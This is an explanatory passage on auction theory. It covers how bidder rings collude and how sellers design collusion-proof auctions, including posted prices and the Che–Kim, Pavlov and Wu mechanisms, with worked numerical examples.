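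The menu did not prevent retaliation. In a 2006 sale, T-Mobile had led in Hawaii for about 60 rounds when Cavalier Wireless outbid it. T-Mobile retook Hawaii and at the same time outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where it placed no other bid. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again. The FCC had considered hiding bidders' identities in that sale but decided there was enough competition to make this unnecessary. It hid them in a 2008 sale, which made it harder for a bidder to know whom to punish.

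Bajari and Yeo compared jump bids, retaliatory bids and straightforward bids in four FCC auctions and concluded that the new rules had limited tacit collusion. Their evidence is only suggestive, because the licences and the industry also changed between sales. MetroPCS objected that anonymity would hurt small firms, which reassure their lenders by pointing to the other companies bidding for the same licences. Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the sale less efficient.

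### A sealed final round

Threats work in an ascending auction because there is always time to carry them out. As a remedy, Klemperer proposes what he calls an Anglo-Dutch auction. The price rises until only two bidders remain, and each then makes a sealed bid no lower than the current price. The higher bidder wins and pays her own bid.

The final round creates the same problem for rings as a first-price auction does. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara form an all-inclusive ring and face a reserve price of 20. Ben can stay in until the final round and bid 21 against Ann's 20, which earns him 59, compared with 20 as his share of the ring's gain. As before, a ring that controls its members' bids can prevent this.

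Klemperer argues that a sealed final round also attracts weaker bidders, who would have little hope of outlasting a strong rival in an ascending auction. Their participation makes it harder to form an all-inclusive ring. The British government planned an Anglo-Dutch auction for four mobile phone licences, with Klemperer as its principal adviser on auction theory, and the design did well in laboratory tests. When a fifth licence became available, the government switched to an ascending auction because the four established operators could no longer win every licence. The sale raised £22.5 billion but provided no field evidence on the Anglo-Dutch design.

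The drawback of an Anglo-Dutch auction is that a weaker bidder sometimes wins an item that a stronger one values more. With only two bidders, it is the same as a first-price auction and equally inefficient. With more bidders, Klemperer expects it to be more efficient than a fully sealed auction, because the ascending stage eliminates all but two bidders and gives those two some idea of what the item is worth to the others.

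## What collusion-proof means, why designers want it and what it rules out

Higher reserve prices and tighter secrecy make collusion less profitable, but bidders may still gain from it. A more ambitious aim is an auction in which bidders never gain by colluding and so have no reason to form a ring. Whether this is worth attempting depends on how much harm rings do and how much it costs to prevent them.

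### How much harm a ring does

Collusion most obviously harms the seller, who loses revenue, but it may not harm society as a whole. A ring with an efficient knockout, like Ann and Ben's, only moves money from the seller to the buyers, so a government that cares equally about all its citizens might not mind.

One reply is that revenue matters to such a government too, because it pays for roads and hospitals that everyone uses (Chen, Micali and Valiant, *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*).

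A second reply is that many rings do not get the item to the bidder who values it most. Weak cartels, bribes and collusion through resale all misallocate it some of the time. Even a ring with a perfect knockout can do so when the seller has several items. Suppose she has two identical items, and Ann, Ben and Cara each want one, which they value at 100, 80 and 60. Each winner pays the highest losing bid. If all three compete, Ann and Ben win and pay 60 each, for a joint gain of 60. If Ann and Ben form a ring and Ben stays away, Ann and Cara win and pay nothing, because there is no losing bid. Ann gains 100 and can give Ben half of it, which leaves both better off than if they had competed. But the second item has gone to Cara, who values it at 20 less than Ben does. The seller loses 120, the ring gains 40 and Cara gains 60, for a net loss of 20.

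*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) shows that this pattern holds generally when identical items are sold under this pricing rule and each bidder wants one item. A ring never wins more items than its members would have won by competing, outsiders are never worse off, and neither revenue nor total value rises. If all bidders' values come from the same distribution, adding one honest bidder for every ring member is enough to restore the original expected total value. The loss of value is therefore serious only when the ring is large.

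How a ring affects outsiders depends on the rules of the auction and of the ring's knockout. A ring at an English auction for one item usually leaves outsiders no worse off, but the ring of stamp dealers, whose members overbid in their knockout, could make an outsider pay more. Records of prosecuted rings provide some measure of this harm. Rings that hurt outsiders may also discourage them from entering, which leaves the rings facing even less competition. For example, a bidder who expects a profit of 5 before inspection costs will spend 4 to inspect the goods, but she will not enter if a ring cuts that profit to 3.3.

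The argument against making an auction collusion-proof is that preventing collusion can do more harm than the collusion itself. As the results below show, the strictest forms of protection require the seller to ignore much of what bids reveal about which bidder values the item most. The item may then go to someone else even when nobody colludes, whereas an efficient ring would have given it to that bidder.

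### Honest bidding by individuals is not enough

Two bidders who lie together may gain a great deal even in a dominant-strategy truthful auction, such as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders report what each combination of items is worth to them, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays for the harm she causes the others, which is the value they could have had without her minus the value they get with her.

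Suppose Gita values a pair of items at 2 but has no use for one alone. Hugo and Iris want one item each and value it at 0.5. If everyone bids their true value, Gita gets both items and pays 1, the combined value Hugo and Iris would have had without her.

If Hugo and Iris each bid 2 instead, their total of 4 beats Gita's 2. Hugo pays nothing because the other bidders' reported value is 2 with him, all of it from Iris, and could be no more than 2 without him. Iris pays nothing for the same reason. The total true value of the allocation falls from 2 to 1, and the seller's revenue falls from 1 to zero.

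Neither Hugo nor Iris could have done this alone. If only Hugo bids 2, they both still win, but he pays 1.5, the difference between Gita's 2 and Iris's 0.5. He loses 1, while Iris gets her item for nothing. A colluder's high bid lowers only the other colluder's price. Once each expects the other to bid 2, neither can gain by backing out, and neither has to pay the other. Chen and colleagues credit Ausubel and Milgrom with showing that two well-informed colluders who hardly value the goods can reduce both total value and revenue to zero.

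### What the bidders are allowed to do together

Definitions of collusion-proofness differ in what they assume a group of bidders can do. The least demanding assumes that bidders can coordinate their reports but cannot pay each other or exchange items. An auction is group strategyproof if no group can misreport, without such payments or exchanges, so that some members gain and none loses.

A second-price auction for one item is not group strategyproof, because Ben can report zero and save Ann 20 without losing anything himself. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, describes a weaker version of group strategyproofness that rules out only lies from which every member of the group gains. The second-price auction meets this weaker condition, because a losing bidder gains nothing unless someone pays him. The VCG auction fails both versions, since Hugo and Iris each gain 0.5.

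*Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) gives an example of how a side payment can make lying profitable under a group strategyproof rule. A product costs 100 to make, and there are a hundred potential buyers. The seller supplies the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost. The first person values a copy at 100, the next 98 value it at 1, and the last values it at 0.99. If everyone is honest, the last person won't pay a share of 1. Without him the share rises above 1, so the 98 drop out too, and the first person pays 100 and gains nothing. If the last person claims a value of 1, everyone buys at 1. He loses 0.01 and the first person gains 99, so both benefit from the lie if the first pays the last any amount between 0.01 and 99.

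They also make the second-price auction group strategyproof with a very small change. Suppose that one time in a hundred, the seller instead picks a bidder at random and offers her the item at a random price. Ben now risks missing a good offer if he reports zero. But with three bidders his expected loss is less than 0.27, while Ann's expected gain is 19.8. Goldberg and Hartline doubt that this auction resists collusion much better than the original. Bidders can even defeat it without paying each other if they randomise their bids. If their values are 10, 9 and 1, the two strongest can each bid a random amount between 1 and 2. Each then wins about half the time, pays at most 2 and does better than by bidding honestly.

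A more demanding definition therefore allows side payments. Schummer calls a rule bribe-proof if no one can gain by lying alone or by paying another person to lie. Only the person who takes the bribe misreports, so such a bribe is about the simplest agreement two bidders could make. Goldberg and Hartline call an auction t-truthful if no group of up to t bidders can raise its members' total profit by lying. Total profit is the right measure because members who can pay each other can share any increase so that all of them gain.

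The VCG auction belongs to a family of rules that also fail this test in other settings. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, studied collective choices between two public projects. According to Schummer's summary, none of these rules resists collusion by groups of a given size whose members can pay each other, for any size smaller than the whole population.

Collusion also depends on what bidders know about each other. If Ann knows that Ben's value is 80, she can pay him to report zero. If she doesn't know his value, Ben may claim it is 80 when it is only 5, and collect the bribe for giving up nothing. Schummer describes a 1996 result by Crémer for choices between two projects. If colluders do not know each other's values, and their private agreement must itself make honesty a dominant strategy, some VCG-type rules resist collusion by any pair. Groups of three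 can manipulate all of these rules, but two of the three can always manipulate the group's agreement.

Bidders' ignorance of each other's values protects an auction less if their collusive agreement only has to work in equilibrium. Eső and Schummer studied second-price auctions in which bribes succeed despite this ignorance. One interpretation they offer is that no efficient, dominant-strategy truthful auction with private values can resist even very simple collusion.

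Under the most demanding definition, members can also pass items to each other. Suppose a seller with plenty of copies offers one to Ann for 30 and one to Ben for 10. Ben can buy at 10 and hand his copy to Ann. Goldberg and Hartline observe that to prevent this, the seller must offer everyone the same price.

### Why side payments lead to posted prices

Goldberg and Hartline prove their main result for sealed-bid auctions in which each bidder wants one thing, so a single number describes her value. Losers pay nothing, and no winner pays more than her bid. Such an auction resists collusion by pairs of bidders who can pay each other if and only if each bidder's chance of winning with a given bid is the same whatever the others bid. Without randomness, this means the seller sets a posted price for each bidder before seeing any bids, though prices may differ between bidders. An auction that resists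 collusion by such pairs also resists collusion by groups of every size.

The proof works because a small lie costs a bidder very little. Suppose Ben's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as his bid rises from 80 to 90. If his value is 80, bidding 90 costs him at most 10 × 0.2, or 2. If this lie raised Ann's profit by more than 2, she could pay him to tell it, so in an auction that resists collusion by pairs, the lie can raise her profit by at most 2.

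The increase can be divided into ten steps of 1, each of which raises Ben's chance by 0.02. Each step can raise Ann's profit by at most 1 × 0.02, so all ten together can raise it by at most 0.2. With a thousand steps, the limit is 0.002. Adding more steps makes the limit as small as one likes, so Ann cannot gain anything when Ben bids more. The same argument shows that she cannot gain when he bids less, so his bid does not affect her profit.

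Schummer reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider range of decisions. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and people's possible values have no gaps, then under a bribe-proof rule nobody's payoff can depend on what anyone else reports. He proves the same for infinitely many outcomes if values can change smoothly. The result holds even if most of each bribe is lost in transaction costs.

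The condition about gaps is necessary. Suppose Ann and Ben each value an item at either 0 or 30. The seller asks 10 and tosses a coin if both want it. When both values are 30, each expects a profit of 10. If Ben stays away, Ann makes 20, which equals their combined profit when both take part, so she cannot gain by paying him to leave. Yet her profit depends on what he does. Now suppose Ben's value could also be 12. When it is 12 and Ann's is 30, their expected profits total 11 if both take part and 20 if he stays away, so Ann could pay him 5 to stay away and both would gain.

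Schummer also shows that if people may care strongly about every aspect of the outcome, only rules that ignore all reports are bribe-proof. This conclusion doesn't apply to posted prices because a buyer cares only about her own item and payment. Posted prices also arise in bargaining between one seller and one buyer over several goods, where *Multidimensional bargaining and posted prices* derives a similar result from collusion-proofness and a few other conditions.

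A posted price doesn't depend on what other bidders reveal about demand, so a seller who knows little about demand can lose a lot of revenue by using one. Goldberg and Hartline consider a seller with unlimited copies who knows only that values lie between 1 and some maximum h. In the worst case, posted prices earn at most 1/ln h of what she could have earned by choosing the best single price after seeing all the values. If h is 1,000, that is about a seventh. A seller who knows how values are distributed can do much better.

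### When there are too few items

A posted price fully protects the seller from collusion only if she can serve everyone who accepts it. If she has one item and a lottery decides which accepting bidder gets it, Ann could pay Ben to stay out, which would improve her own chance of winning. If the members of a ring can pass the item to one another, the ring may instead send extra applicants to improve its chance.

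Suppose the price is 10, Ann values the item at 30 and Cara, an outsider, values it at 20. Each has a half chance of getting it, so Ann's expected gain is 10 and Cara's is 5. Ann's partner Ben values the item at only 5 and would not normally apply. If he applies and agrees to pass the item to Ann should he win, their ring's chance of getting it rises to 2/3 and its expected gain to 13.3. Cara's chance falls to 1/3 and her expected gain to 3.3. The seller receives 10 either way, so only Cara is worse off.

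A large ring can substantially crowd out outsiders. Suppose there are only a few items, and 20 ring members and 20 outsiders face a price that about half of each group would honestly accept. If everyone applied honestly, outsiders would get half the items on average. If all 20 ring members apply, about ten of the 30 applicants are outsiders, and their share falls to about a third. Kudva and colleagues derive a general limit on what outsiders receive in such cases.

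The seller could draw one bidder by lot before anyone applies and offer the item only to that bidder. Side payments would then be useless, but Ben could still buy for Ann if the seller drew him. The lottery is also very wasteful, because if only one of ten bidders wants the item, that bidder gets the offer one time in ten.

No other rule that resists pairs with side payments can guarantee more than this. Suppose a seller with one item promised each of ten bidders more than a one-in-ten chance of getting it when no one else wants it. A bidder's chance cannot depend on the other bids, so each bidder must have the same chance when all ten want the item. The ten chances would then add up to more than one, and the seller would sometimes owe the item to more than one bidder. Goldberg and Hartline conclude that no auction of this kind can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best total value when the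 number of bidders is unlimited.

Sellers with many items can do better if they accept a small risk of manipulation. Goldberg and Hartline's method bases the price on randomly rounded counts of the bidders willing to pay various prices. Suppose 1,000 bidders are willing to pay some price. A ring of five can move the count at most to 995 or 1,005. The seller rounds the count down to the nearest point on a scale that has a random starting point and doubles at each step. The chance that one of the points falls in that range is about 1.4 per cent. If none does, the ring cannot change the rounded count at that price.

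The full auction must protect the count at every price that matters, but the risk still shrinks as the number of winners grows relative to the size of the ring. A related auction for a limited number of items achieves, on average, at least 1/32 of the highest possible total value. This guarantee is weak but holds for any values, and the auction may often do better. Neither method helps someone selling a single item, such as a painting.

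### A posted price with the seller's own knockout

A seller with one item might settle for protecting her revenue. *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction* (Wu, 2025) looks for the auction with the highest guaranteed average revenue when bidders may or may not collude. The seller assumes that ring members don't know each other's values, that they collude only if they do at least as well on average as by playing honestly, and that nobody subsidises the ring. She does not assume that the ring maximises its gain, since it might buy less often than is most profitable because its members cannot monitor each other closely or are afraid of being caught.

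Wu proposes that the seller post a price and run the knockout herself. The bidder with the highest value buys if that value is above the price. The seller keeps the posted price and redistributes the rest of the knockout proceeds among the bidders. The best posted price equals the best reserve price against a ring that includes every bidder.

The table applies Wu's definition of the worst case to two bidders with uniform values. For them, the best price is 0.577.

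| Rule, with a price of 0.577 | Revenue from honest bidders | Revenue from an efficient ring | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction with this reserve | 0.410 | 0.385 | 0.238 |
| Posted price, winner drawn at random | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.283 |
| Posted price with the seller's knockout | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

Honest bidders in the second-price auction earn a combined 0.128 on average. A ring that buys only when its highest value is above about 0.77 earns the same and pays the seller 0.238. With the seller's knockout, honest bidders earn 0.153, the most anyone could earn at that price. A ring that bought less often would leave them worse off, so they would not join it.

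The seller's knockout protects against rings that pass up profitable purchases, so whether it is worth having depends on how likely that worst case is. Wu also proves that if the ring maximises its gain, a plain posted price is as good as one with the seller's knockout. In the table, a second-price auction is then at least as good as either, and it earns 0.025 more if the bidders are honest.

Wu's seller cannot reach the no-collusion optimum, which is 0.417 in this example. Under different assumptions, some other designs can reach it by exploiting what ring members hide from each other. *Auction Design in the Presence of Collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) describes one, and the next section explains how these designs work.

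Chen and colleagues argue that in auctions of many different items, a seller who knows nothing about the bidders' values cannot guarantee herself any fixed share of those values if all the bidders collude, because she must in effect accept whatever price the ring names. They therefore aim for a high sum of revenue and total value, and try to use what colluders know about each other.

### Guessing who is colluding

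Kudva and colleagues consider a seller with several identical items and bidders who each want one. They suggest using a machine-learning classifier to guess whether each bidder is honest or colluding, for example from past bids. The auction then has three stages.

1. The seller sets one price for everyone, using the lower bids of the bidders labelled honest.
2. Those bidders buy if their bids are above the price.
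3. The seller offers any remaining items at the same price to the bidders labelled as colluders, and draws lots if too many accept.

It is difficult to use honest bids to set prices without letting winners influence what they pay. Suppose there are two items and the bidders labelled honest have bid 70, 50 and 40. The seller first looks only at the 40 and commits to a price of at least 40, so the bidder who offered 40 cannot win. She can then choose a price, or look at the 50 and commit to a price of at least 50. With each further bid she looks at, she learns more about demand but rules out another buyer. She decides when to stop by comparing the expected results of stopping and continuing, which requires knowing how values are distributed.

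If every label is correct, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for honest bidders. It is also the ring's best policy, because the ring's bids affect neither the price nor the number of items left for it. Sending Ben as an extra applicant doesn't help the ring, since he can only take a place in the lottery from another member. This argument requires all the colluders to belong to one ring. If there were two rings, each could send extra applicants at the other's expense.

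If some labels are wrong, honest bidders still do best by bidding their values, but the ring may gain by lying. Kudva and colleagues calculate a minimum for the expected total value. They assume values come independently from a known distribution, the ring follows a particular bidding strategy, and there are more correctly labelled honest bidders than items.

The minimum is the total value the auction would produce if the missed colluders were absent and everyone else bid honestly, minus the number of wrongly accused honest bidders multiplied by an expected gap. The gap is the amount, if any, by which the highest value among the accused exceeds the (r + 1)th-highest value among the correctly labelled honest bidders, where r is the number of items. The same deduction applies to the guarantee for the total value of the items that honest bidders receive.

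Missing a colluder does less harm than labelling an honest bidder as one. A colluder labelled honest can bid low to reduce the price, but only by giving up his own chance of an item. At worst, the auction works as though he had not taken part. An honest bidder labelled as a colluder has to wait for leftover items and then compete with ring members who apply even though the price is above their values. She is in the same position as Cara was when Ben applied.

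With ten items, values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 50 honest bidders correctly labelled as honest, wrongly labelling five other bidders as colluders lowers the guaranteed total value by about 0.45, and wrongly labelling 20 lowers it by about 3.4. The total value of ten items cannot exceed 10, so the guarantee is weak if the classifier labels bidders as colluders too readily.

Kudva and colleagues' formula for total value counts each item at what it is worth to the bidder who wins it in the auction. But in their proofs and simulations, the ring passes its items to the members who value them most, which affects total value. Side payments don't affect it, because one member's payment is another's receipt.

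The choice matters in the example with Ann, Ben and Cara at a posted price of 10. If Ben stays away, the item is worth 25 on average to whoever gets it. If he applies, the average is 18.3 if we count his wins at his own value, but 26.7 if we count them at Ann's because he passes the item to her. Kudva and colleagues state that collusion at a posted price never increases total value. In this example, that is true only if we ignore Ben passing the item to Ann. If Cara valued the item at 40 instead of 20, the ring would reduce total value whichever way we counted Ben's wins.

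Kudva and colleagues simulated the auction with ten items and 110 bidders, and varied the share of colluders from 10 to 90 per cent. They measured revenue, total value and the value of the items that honest bidders received, each as a percentage of its level in a VCG auction without collusion. The table gives the lowest percentage on any of the three measures at any level of collusion. In the last row, the seller has no information about collusion and labels bidders by tossing a coin.

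| Auction | Uniform values | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Posted price | 24% | 38% |
| Classifier-based, coin-toss labels | 80% | 57% |

With perfect labels, the auction kept at least 93 per cent of revenue with uniform values and 80 per cent with exponential values. But it also did well with coin-toss labels, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from dividing the bidders into two groups and serving one first, not from identifying the ring. Poor labels can still harm honest bidders. When most bidders colluded and values were exponential, a classifier that labelled bidders as colluders at random, in proportion to the number of colluders, left honest bidders worse off than either of the other auctions. The simulations do not cover a ring that changes its behaviour over time to mislead the classifier.

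### When the auctioneer can join the ring

All these designs assume that the party running the auction follows its rules, which is doubtful in blockchain fee auctions. Users of a blockchain offer fees to have their transactions added to a shared record, and a miner, who assembles the next batch, decides which ones to include. A miner who receives the fees can also collude with users. Suppose the fee is fixed at 0.8 and a user's transaction is worth 0.6 to her. If the miner knows this, he can secretly refund 0.3, and both gain. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, consider only collusion that is voluntary and gives its participants no reason to lie. They prove that, with a single bidder, a fee rule resists such collusion and makes honest bidding optimal if and only if it is a posted price that is not too high. For example, suppose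 the miner knows only that the user's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. He must then offer the same refund to users who would have paid the full fee. At a fee of 0.8, refunding 0.3 to everyone still raises his average income from 0.16 to 0.25. At a fee of 0.5, any refund lowers his income; a refund of 0.1, for example, reduces it from 0.25 to 0.24.

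## Mechanisms that turn the ring's private information against it

A posted price protects the seller because it ignores what bids reveal. Another approach exploits the fact that ring members hide their values from each other as well as from the seller. They cannot collude well until they have persuaded each other to be honest. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, in papers published in 1997 and 2000, showed that the rules of a sale or contract can make this persuasion so expensive that the ring gains nothing by colluding.

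In their model, a ring centre proposes a side agreement after the bidders agree to join the seller's auction. The agreement sets out what members will report to the seller and what they will pay each other, and it must meet three conditions.

1. Each member does best to tell the centre her true value if the others do.
2. The ring pays for everything itself, so the side payments sum to zero.
3. Every member, whatever her value, expects at least as much as she would earn if the agreement fell through and everyone bid for herself.

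Any member can veto the ring's agreement. Getting members to report their values truthfully costs the ring money, because a member with a high value could claim a low one. The ring must therefore let her earn more than a member whose value really is low. At an ordinary auction, it can pay for this out of what it saves on the price. The seller needs rules under which the ring saves nothing on the price.

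Laffont and Martimort studied regulated firms and public goods, not auctions. Their models had two parties, each with two possible types, such as firms with high or low costs. Preventing collusion cost the regulator nothing when the parties' types were independent, but it did have a cost when they were correlated.

### Selling the whole business for a fixed sum

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extended the first of these results to a wide class of sales and contracts. Its method in effect sells the whole business to the bidders for a fixed sum. If the bidders' combined payment is the same whatever they report, they cannot reduce it by lying together. The difficulty is dividing the payment so that each bidder still wants to take part and report honestly.

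Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without collusion, the seller's best choice is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, which earns 5/12, or about 0.417, on average. Che and Kim's method turns this auction into a fixed-sum auction in three steps.

1. The seller works out what a bidder with each value would pay on average in the original auction. A bidder with value v above 1/2 would pay v²/2 + 1/8, and a bidder with a lower value would pay nothing.
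2. Both bidders report their values, and the item goes to the same bidder as before. If neither value is above 1/2, the seller keeps it.
3. Each bidder pays the other the amount from step 1 that matches her own report, and also pays the seller a fee of 0.208, half of 0.417.

A bidder cannot affect what she receives from the other bidder, which averages 0.208 and cancels her fee. Her expected payment for any report is therefore the same as in the original auction, so she has the same reasons to take part and report honestly.

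Let Ann's value be 0.8 and Ben's 0.6. The table shows what happens if Ben agrees to report zero. A negative payment is money received.

| Auction | Ben's report | Ann pays | Ben pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, reserve 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Second-price, reserve 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Fixed sum | 0.6 | 0.348 | 0.068 | 0.417 |
| Fixed sum | 0 | 0.653 | −0.237 | 0.417 |

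In the second-price auction, Ben's lie saves the pair 0.1. In the fixed-sum auction, it only moves money from Ann to Ben.

The pair might still want to change who gets the item. One time in four, both values are below 1/2 and the seller keeps the item, although the bidders have paid her 0.417. They would like one of them to claim a high value and take it, which would add 0.083 to their combined value on average.

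The first condition on the side agreement prevents this. Suppose the ring gives the item to the member who values it most whenever her value is above some cutoff. The table compares what the ring has left after paying the seller with the minimum its members must earn to stay honest and be willing to join.

| Cutoff | Average value obtained | Left after paying 0.417 | Profit members must earn | Shortfall |
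|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.624 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.523 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.011 |

The ring breaks even only if it uses the seller's own cutoff of 0.5. To break even with any other plan, it would have to collect 0.417 from willing, honest bidders while allocating the item differently. But the most any auction can collect from them is 0.417, and only with the original allocation.

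Che and Kim point out that the seller doesn't need to know how the ring shares its gains or whether members can pass the item to each other. She may not even need to run the auction. A buyer facing two suppliers, each with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, would pay 2/3 on average in a competitive auction. He could instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the supplier who asks for more, who would then act like a prime contractor and pay the other supplier's asking price to have the job done.

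The method can also work against a ring that leaves some bidders out, if the seller can identify two of its members. She sells to everyone else on ordinary terms, such as those of a second-price auction, and makes the two known members guarantee her total revenue. If Ann and Ben are those members and their bids reduce what Cara pays, they have to make up the difference.

The problem is harder when bidders' values are correlated. With two bidders who each have two possible values, the seller has eight payments to set and twelve equations to satisfy. Adding a third bidder with three possible values gives her 36 payments and 29 equations. Che and Kim show that with three or more bidders, the method works for almost all probabilities, except when there are exactly three bidders with two possible values each. It generally fails with two bidders, as Laffont and Martimort had found. When it works,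 the seller can in theory also take the bidders' entire profit, which suggests that the result depends heavily on her knowing the exact probabilities.

### When bidders can stay away together

The fixed-sum auction assumes that bidders collude only after signing up. If they can talk beforehand, Ann and Ben will stay away whenever both values are below 0.417. Otherwise they will take part and make sure one of them gets the item. This strategy lowers the seller's average revenue to 0.344, below the 0.385 she could get from the ring with a well-chosen reserve price.

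In *Auction design in the presence of collusion*, Pavlov solves this problem by charging the bidders only when the item sells. For two bidders with uniform values, the price is 5/9 (about 0.556), and the rules are as follows.

- If only one bidder makes a bid, she gets the item and pays the seller 0.556.
- If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays her bid to the loser, and the loser pays the seller 0.556.
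- If neither bids, nobody pays anything.

In equilibrium, a bidder with value v above 1/2 bids v/3 + 0.361, and one with a lower value stays out. The item sells three times in four, and the seller earns 5/12 on average, the most it could earn without collusion. If Ann's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.6, Ann pays Ben 0.628, Ben pays the seller 0.556, and both make a profit.

Bidders with values between 0.5 and 0.556 risk paying more than the item is worth to them, which happens if they are the only bidder. They bid anyway because they are likely to lose if the other bidder also bids, and the loser receives more on average than she has to pay the seller.

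A ring that acted as a single buyer would avoid those purchases. It would buy only when one member's value was above 0.556, and its average profit would rise from 0.1667 to 0.1683. But if the members shared the gain equally, those with values above about 0.53 would do worse. A member with a value of 1 expects 0.375 from honest play and only 0.360 from the ring's plan, so she vetoes it. Most of the benefit goes to members with low values, who expect 0.015 instead of nothing. The ring can't move this money to members with high values, because others would then claim high values too. Pavlov proves that every other plan that changes the outcome also makes somebody worse off.

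When all the bidders belong to the ring and their values come from the same distribution, with distribution function F and density f, a general condition determines whether this works. Let v* be the lowest value at which the seller sells in the no-collusion optimum, and let R* be her average revenue in that optimum divided by the probability of a sale. Under standard assumptions about the distribution, she can reach the optimum if and only if v* + F(v*)/f(v*) is at least R*. In the two-bidder example, the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the right side is 0.556, so the condition holds.

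Che and Kim (2009), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, independently reached similar results and also covered rings that exclude some bidders. They find that the seller can reach the no-collusion optimum if at least one bidder is outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if the optimum leaves the item unsold with a non-trivial probability. In each case, the members of a ring would sometimes not get the item even without collusion, because someone outside the ring values it more or no bidder values it enough.

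A "non-trivial" probability of no sale has to be more than just positive. Suppose the two bidders' values are spread evenly between a and a + 1. By Pavlov's condition, the seller can reach the optimum only if a is at most about 0.63. At that limit, the optimum leaves the item unsold 3.5 per cent of the time. If a is 0.8, the optimum still leaves the item unsold 1 per cent of the time, but the seller cannot reach it. The original example, where a is 0 and the item goes unsold 25 per cent of the time, is well within the limit.

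### Why the seller must sometimes keep the item

Now suppose both values are between 10 and 11. If bidders could not collude, the seller would always sell, for 10.333 on average. An all-inclusive ring that can stay out of the auction will sometimes refuse any given price above 10, because both members' values may be below that price. A seller who insists on selling every time therefore gets only 10.

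The seller earns more on average if she is prepared to keep the item. At a price of 10.05, a ring acting as one buyer refuses only when both values are below 10.05, which happens one time in 400. Compared with selling at 10, she loses 10 when the ring refuses, which averages out to 0.025 per sale, and gains 0.05 the rest of the time. Che and Kim (2009) find that the best collusion-proof auction always has some chance of not selling to any ring member, whether or not the seller can earn as much as she could without collusion.

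In this example, Pavlov's best single-price auction charges 10.194 and leaves the item unsold about 1 per cent of the time. It earns 10.098, compared with 10.025 from the best reserve price against an efficient ring, so it recovers about a quarter of what the seller loses to collusion. Treating the two bidders differently and sometimes selling them a chance of getting the item raises revenue slightly, to 10.105, but only if they cannot pass the item to each other. Pavlov leaves open what the best possible auction is.

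### Rings that cannot make side payments

A weak cartel cannot use side payments to compensate its members. An auction is proof against such a cartel if bidders who already know their own values cannot coordinate in a way that makes some of them better off and none worse off. Che and colleagues show in their 2018 paper that neither the efficient auction nor the revenue-maximising one meets this standard unless every bidder's values have a concave distribution, meaning that the density never rises as values increase. A flat density satisfies this condition but not Condorelli's stricter one for standard auctions.

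When all bidders' values come from the same distribution, whose density rises to a peak and then falls, Che and colleagues find that the best collusion-proof method starts with a standard auction with a minimum bid. If nobody bids that much, the seller negotiates with the bidders one after another. This fits the earlier results on weak cartels, since competition survives most easily among bidders with high values, where the density is falling, and one-to-one negotiation doesn't rely on competition.

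Sequential offers can protect a seller against a weak cartel. Suppose the seller offers the item to Ann for 0.625 and, if she refuses, to Ben for 0.5. If their values are uniform between 0 and 1, the seller earns 0.391 on average, compared with 0.385 from the best reserve price against identical bids. Ann already gets the item whenever she wants it at her price, and Ben can't pay her to refuse it, so they have no useful agreement to make. In a strong cartel, Ann would always refuse, and Ben would buy at 0.5 whenever either of them valued the item at more than that, then pass it to Ann if she valued it more. The seller would earn only 0.375 on average.

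### Agreements made before members know their values

Pavlov's auction depends on members with high values vetoing the ring's plan, which they can't do if they agreed to the plan before they knew their values. Contractors who collude for years may judge a plan by their average profit over many jobs. In the two-bidder example, the ring's plan raises each member's average profit from 0.0833 to 0.0841, so members who judged it this way would accept it, and the seller would earn 0.384 instead of 0.417.

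In an April 2025 paper, Karen Wu of the University of Chicago designed the posted price with a seller-run knockout for long-running rings of this kind. Wu's payments follow the same principle as Che and Kim's. The seller first works out how much each bidder must pay on average, given her report, so that she reports honestly. The seller then sets transfers between the bidders so that their combined payment always equals the posted price if the item sells and zero if it doesn't.

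Pavlov's auction guarantees about 0.350 in the two-bidder example by Wu's worst-case standard, compared with 0.385 for Wu's auction. Pavlov's auction earns more than Wu's if members already know their values when they decide whether to collude.

A practical drawback of Wu's design is that people might enter just to be paid, since a bidder with no use for the item receives about 0.013 on average in the example. Wu also considers a seller who never pays bidders. Under certain conditions, the best auction of a simple type then charges the highest bidder a fixed price if that bidder's value is above a threshold, but sometimes gives the item to someone else.

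### Members who know each other's values

If ring members know each other's values, they don't have to pay each other to report them honestly, and the ring can act as one buyer. Local contractors who have seen each other's work for years may come close to this. The table compares what Pavlov's auction and the best reserve price earn from an all-inclusive ring of two whose members know each other's values.

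| | Values 0 to 1, hidden | Values 0 to 1, known to members | Values 10 to 11, hidden | Values 10 to 11, known to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reserve price | 0.385 | 0.385 | 10.025 | 10.025 |
| Pavlov's auction | 0.417 | 0.384 | 10.098 | 9.809 |

With values between 0 and 1, the seller has little to lose by trying Pavlov's auction. With values between 10 and 11, she gains 0.07 if the members' values are hidden from each other and loses 0.22 if they aren't, so she should use it only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that they are hidden. The difference arises because the price of 10.194 is well above what a single buyer would always be willing to pay.

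### What happens when a member refuses

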